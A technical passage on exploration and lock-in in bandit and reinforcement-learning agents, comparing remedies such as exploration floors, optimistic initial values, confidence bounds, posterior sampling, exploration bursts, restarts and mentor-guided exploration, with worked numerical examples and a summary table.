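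Discounting matters most for whether lock-in is defensible. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, lists the general claim that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning as a "myth". Brezzi and Lai extended Rothschild's result to many arms in 2000, but Kelly had shown in 1981 that incomplete learning occurs only with discounting. As the discount factor approaches 1, the rule reduces to pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far, and a learner that follows it identifies the better arm.

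This weakens the defence of lock-in for many artificial learners. At a discount of 0.99, a reward 1,000 trials ahead has a weight of about 0.00004. If the agent will run for a million trials and its designer cares about all of them equally, stopping exploration can be optimal under the discount but still bad for the designer.

Even without discounting, the length of the run limits how much exploration is worthwhile. The survey reports that a learner that explores two arms equally and then commits to one should spend about √(2T) of its T trials exploring, if all success rates are equally likely beforehand. For 10,000 trials, this is about 141, or 70 per arm. If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the worse arm looks better after this exploration roughly 12% of the time. This risk is acceptable under the rule because most pairs of arms are easier to tell apart.

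### A price at which the seller learns nothing

A seller that looks only one sale ahead can lock in to a suboptimal price even when the information it needs would cost almost nothing. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller that knows demand follows one of two linear models. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best prices are about 0.78 and 1.33, respectively. At a price of 1, both models give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller can't learn which model is true from whether the customer buys.

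Suppose the seller puts a probability of 2/3 on the second model and chooses the price with the highest expected revenue on the next sale. That price is exactly 1. The customer's decision at that price leaves the seller's beliefs unchanged, so the seller keeps charging 1 forever and loses 6% to 8% of the revenue it could have earned.

Averaging over the two models creates the trap here. Neither model is a decoy, because neither makes 1 the best price. A seller that acted on whichever model fitted better would charge 0.78 or 1.33, and would learn from either price.

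Escaping this lock-in costs the seller very little, so it has little reason to stop exploring. If it charged 1.10, its expected revenue under its own beliefs would fall from 0.500 to 0.495 per customer, and the two models would predict different chances of a sale, 41% and 47%, so customers' responses would help show which model is right. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller learns the truth exponentially fast if its prices always keep the two predictions at least a fixed distance apart. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive.

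### Exploration where mistakes can be fatal

The calculation changes when a trial can do permanent damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, start with a harmless example of an agent that stops exploring for good reasons. One action always pays 0.5, and the other pays 0 until some unknown time, then switches to 1 permanently. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the switch never happening and 25% to it having already happened, and spreads the remaining 25% over later times. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

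Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying it. Now suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. The chance that the change never comes rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

so the agent never tries again. If the change comes at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its existence. Its estimate is wrong and its data can't correct it, yet given what it knew, stopping was right.

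A designer might want the stronger guarantee that, in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward will, with probability 1, approach the best achievable from its current position. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent strongly asymptotically optimal. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, any event such an agent could cause either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recognisable opportunities to destroy itself.

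The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times, although it has endless opportunities. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries this course once more, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it would stop trying in this one too and miss the reward, which would violate the guarantee. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, and if any course of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying it each time, it will eventually be destroyed.

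The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Breadth of the promise:** it has to cover every computable environment. The convergence theorems for GLIE policies promise less, because they assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible damage.
- **No heaven:** in the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could safely stop exploring.
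- **Continued access:** opportunities for destruction must keep recurring, each with a chance above some fixed minimum.

How serious it is to be "incapacitated" also depends on the agent. Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, whereas an autopilot with no way to crash would lose most of its ability to fly. For agents that are only optimal on average over time, they proved a slightly weaker result, in which the event regularly happens or becomes inaccessible.

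The result gives no time limit, and the time depends enormously on how fast exploration decays. Suppose each try of a neglected action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. With two actions and epsilon fixed at 0.01, the agent tries the neglected action once every 200 steps on average and survives for an average of 200,000 steps. If epsilon instead decays as 1/t, destruction is still certain in the limit, but its probability takes around 10⁶⁰⁰ steps to reach one half. This schedule is nearly harmless because it explores so rarely, which also makes it nearly useless for correcting mistakes.

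### The cost of a floor

Where mistakes do little harm, the simplest protection is an exploration floor, a minimum rate below which exploration never decays. With two arms and epsilon fixed at 0.01, the learner picks the non-greedy arm in 0.5% of steps. If that arm's average reward is lower by 0.1, the floor reduces average reward by 0.0005 per step. A learner locked in to the worse arm loses 0.1 per step. Ignoring the time needed to correct a mistake, the floor is worthwhile when the probability of lock-in exceeds 0.5%. This threshold doesn't depend on the gap between the arms, because both losses are proportional to it.

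Correction time matters in short runs. Suppose a learner's better arm has a true success rate of 0.6 but failed on its only try, while the other arm's average has settled at 0.5. The learner makes an average of about 20 more exploratory tries of the better arm before it stays with that arm, counting relapses after it first switches. At one try every 200 steps, this takes 4,000 steps and loses about 400 points.

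If 20% of learners start with this mistake, the average loss over a run of 100,000 steps is 2,000 points without a floor and about 130 with one. Of those 130 points, 80 come from slow corrections and 50 from the floor itself. A run of 1,000 steps would usually be too short for the floor to help.

A floor on epsilon is harder to justify if random actions are much worse than the lock-in the designer fears. Suppose a random action loses 1 point on average, because some actions are very bad, while lock-in would lose 0.1 points per step. Keeping epsilon at 0.01 then reduces reward by 0.01 points per step, so the floor is worthwhile only if the probability of lock-in is above 10%.

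A designer can also guarantee a minimum amount of sampling for the option where data is needed most. Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules assign more patients to the better treatment in a clinical trial but leave too little data for a reliable comparison at the end. They propose letting such a rule choose among the experimental treatments while a fixed share of patients still receives the standard one.

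### Optimistic initial values

A floor on the exploration rate makes the learner explore an action that has failed once as often as one that has failed a thousand times. Directed methods focus exploration on actions the learner knows little about. The oldest of these methods starts every value estimate too high and then acts greedily. Each try pulls an action's estimate down towards its true value, so rarely tried actions keep high estimates and the greedy learner chooses them.

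Even-Dar and Mansour (2001), in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, worked out how high the estimates must start. Let V be the highest possible long-run reward and T the number of tries after which an average is reliable. They set the initial value to

V / [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)]

where α₁ to α_T are the learning rates on the first T tries. The product is the share of the initial value that survives those tries. Even if every one of them pays nothing, the estimate is still at least V, so no run of bad luck that short can make the action look worse than it is.

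For example, suppose rewards in a bandit lie between 0 and 1, and the initial value counts as one earlier sample. To guarantee each arm 100 tries, the initial value must be 101. If the arms' average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the learner pulls the worse arm about 1,000 times before its estimate falls to about 0.6, and loses about 100 points of reward in total. After that, it loses nothing more. An initial value of 1 would be far too low, because two rewards of 0 would bring the better arm's estimate down to 1/3, and the other arm's average would probably never fall that far.

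The proof guarantees that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, the learner's policy eventually comes within a chosen margin of the optimal one. The remaining failures can be permanent, because the initial optimism is finite and is not renewed. The proof assumes that the designer knows the highest possible reward and that every state can be reached from every other, and it covers only learners that store their value estimates in a table. In a neural network, training on the actions the learner has tried also changes its estimates for untried actions, so the optimism can disappear before the learner has acted on it.

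Even-Dar and Mansour also describe incremental Q-learning, which renews the learner's optimism about actions it has passed over. Each time the learner passes over an action, it adds a small bonus to that action's score, and when it takes the action, the bonus returns to zero. The increments get smaller the more often the learner has taken the action, but they stay the same size between uses, so the bonus eventually exceeds any gap in the estimates. With suitable learning rates, the policy converges to the optimal one with probability 1, and the share of inferior actions falls to zero. In a test on a 50-state problem, averaged over ten runs, the method behaved much like epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 10,000/t.

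### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound gives each arm a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with every try and grows slowly while the learner neglects the arm. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the trial and n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. If an arm is neglected, n stays fixed while ln t keeps rising, so its score eventually overtakes the others.

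This keeps a single unlucky sample from making the learner abandon the better arm for good. After the better arm fails once, its average is 0 and its bonus is √(2 ln t). The learner tries it again by the seventh trial at the latest, even if the other arm has succeeded every time.

For bandits with rewards in a known range, UCB1's expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, but the constant factor is large. For arms worth 0.6 and 0.5, a rough calculation that ignores noise gives about 880 pulls of the worse arm in the first 10,000 trials, a loss of 88 points. A learner that has already ranked the arms correctly and explores at a floor rate of 0.01 would lose only 5. Over a million trials, UCB1 would lose about 250 points and the learner with the floor would lose 500.

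*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* compared confidence-bound rules with the exactly optimal Bayesian design, for trials of up to 2,400 patients and success rates 0.2 apart. With the factor of 2 in the formula, or a factor of 1, the rule lost five to ten times as many successes as the optimal design. With a factor of 0.18, it lost only about twice as many as the optimal design, but the existing proofs covered only factors above 1. A designer who wants a proven guarantee therefore has to accept much more exploration than seems necessary.

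The protection can fail if the designer assumes the wrong reward range. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 100, but the designer uses a bonus meant for rewards between 0 and 1. If a good arm's only reward so far was 0 and its rival averages 50, the good arm's bonus has to reach about 50 before the agent tries it again, which takes around 10⁵⁴³ trials.

The method also needs a meaningful count n. An agent that sees camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice, so a designer has to decide which situations to treat as the same. Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend confidence bounds to environments that a finite set of states can't describe.

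### Posterior sampling

In Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, the learner draws at random from its beliefs about the arms and picks the arm that is best in that draw. It therefore picks each arm with the same probability it assigns to that arm being the best.

Suppose a learner using posterior sampling starts from a uniform prior on one arm, and the rival arm is known to succeed half the time. After one failure, the uncertain arm gets 25% of the trials. After three failures, it gets 6%, and after ten, about one in 2,000. The optimal discounted learner described earlier would abandon it after the third failure. Under posterior sampling, the probability of another try falls as evidence against the arm accumulates, but not with time alone.

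In general environments, the learner draws a complete model of the world and follows that model's best policy for a while. Cohen and colleagues explain that this works because the true model never loses all its probability, so the learner keeps drawing it and becomes thoroughly familiar with the optimal policy. When the learner draws a false model that predicts better results from another policy, it tries that policy and finds the prediction wrong. The learner therefore behaves optimally on average over time, though not necessarily at every late step.

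All this requires the prior to give the true model a positive probability. If the prior rules out success rates above 0.5 for an arm, no amount of sampling will make the learner expect 0.6. Designers of large neural networks can also only approximate the posterior, and if the approximation narrows too early, the learner stops exploring, just as a greedy learner does.

Posterior sampling also doesn't account for danger. It is as likely to try a harmful action as a harmless one if both have the same chance of being best, and the ruin theorem applies to it. Epsilon-greedy isn't safer in dangerous environments. With epsilon at 1/t, it may also miss effects that appear less and less often, for instance once every 2ᵗ steps.

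### Raising exploration again

If a learner has already locked in, the most efficient repair is a burst of exploration. With two arms, 306 steps at an epsilon of 1 give about 153 tries of the neglected arm, the number an auditor needed to detect an advantage of 0.1. If the greedy arm is better by 0.1, the burst loses about 15 points. Trying the neglected arm as often at an epsilon of 0.01 loses the same amount but takes 30,600 steps, so a burst allows an earlier correction without increasing the expected loss. A designer who can't detect lock-in could schedule one burst every 100,000 steps, at an average loss of about 0.00015 points per step.

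Bursts help even more in long tasks such as the 20-step one discussed earlier, where a low epsilon makes success practically impossible.

New data correct an estimate only slowly if the learning rate has decayed as well. Suppose a neglected arm has an estimated reward of 0 and a true average of 0.6, while a rival arm is worth 0.5. If every try returns the average reward, the neglected arm's estimate passes 0.5 after about 17 tries with a learning rate of 0.1, but takes about 18,000 with a rate of 0.0001.

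If the learning rate is still falling, the estimate for the neglected arm may never reach its true value. With a rate that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, all updates after step 10,000 would together close less than 0.5% of the gap, even if the learner tried that arm on every step. The designer therefore has to raise the learning rate along with epsilon. But a high constant rate also makes the good estimates fluctuate, which is how Vivanti's simulated learners came to neglect the better arm. Averaging each arm's rewards separately avoids the problem, because an arm with few tries still has a high learning rate.

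A neural network may also fail to respond because it has lost its ability to learn from new data, as in the primacy bias experiments. In that case, the repair must include resetting part of the network.

### Restarting and exploring elsewhere

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint restores the learning rate, the exploration settings and the network's ability to learn together. The designer loses the training done since that checkpoint, and the method is reliable only if the checkpoint predates the mistake. If the checkpoint already contains the misleading estimate and each run continued from it has an independent 90% chance of locking in, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. In that case, changing the exploration settings at the restart is more useful than repeating the run with the same ones.

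Developers can run dangerous trials safely in simulation, as those who build driving agents do. A simulator built from physics or from other people's data can give the agent new information about a neglected action, but one that the agent learned from its own recent experience contains no evidence about that action, and practising in it can confirm a false belief. Even a good simulator may be wrong about situations that nobody has measured, so a promising discovery still needs some real trials.

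Where no simulator is good enough, an agent can let a more experienced mentor explore for it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to a mentor for a stretch of time when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's policy. In a simple simulated environment with permanent consequences and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

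Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters, and Mentee is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance. It may never learn about a good action that the mentor never tries, so it can still be locked in to behaviour that is worse than the best policy. This risk comes from giving up the guarantee of full optimality, and it may be worth accepting where ruin is possible.

### The remedies compared

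The numerical costs in the table refer to the two-armed examples above. Replay weights, entropy controls and separate behaviour policies, described earlier, can also keep neglected actions in a network's training data.

| Remedy | Cost | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration floor of 0.01 | 0.0005 per step, without end | correct values in a table if every state stays reachable; never fully greedy | proofs; simulations of competing sellers |
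| Optimistic initial values | about 100 points in total | close to optimal, with a probability below 1 | proof by Even-Dar and Mansour; common use in practice |
| Bonus that grows while an action waits | falls towards zero per step | optimal in the limit, for tables | proof and one 50-state simulation |
| Upper confidence bounds | about 88 points in 10,000 trials, then growing logarithmically | logarithmic loss in bandits with a known reward range | proof; best arm abandoned in 2% of 1,000 runs by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, against 48% for a greedy learner |
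| Posterior sampling | falls as evidence accumulates | optimal on average over time if the prior includes the truth | proof; best arm abandoned in 1% of the same test's runs |
| Burst of exploration | about 15 points per 306 steps | none if the learner has stopped learning | temporary random starts helped in all 20 pairs of small networks tested by Shi and colleagues |
| Earlier checkpoint | the discarded training | none | one resumed run by Tai and colleagues |
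| Simulation | building and checking the simulator | only as good as the simulator | depends on the task |
| Mentor | the mentor's time, needed less and less | at least the mentor's performance | proof and one small simulation by Cohen and colleagues |
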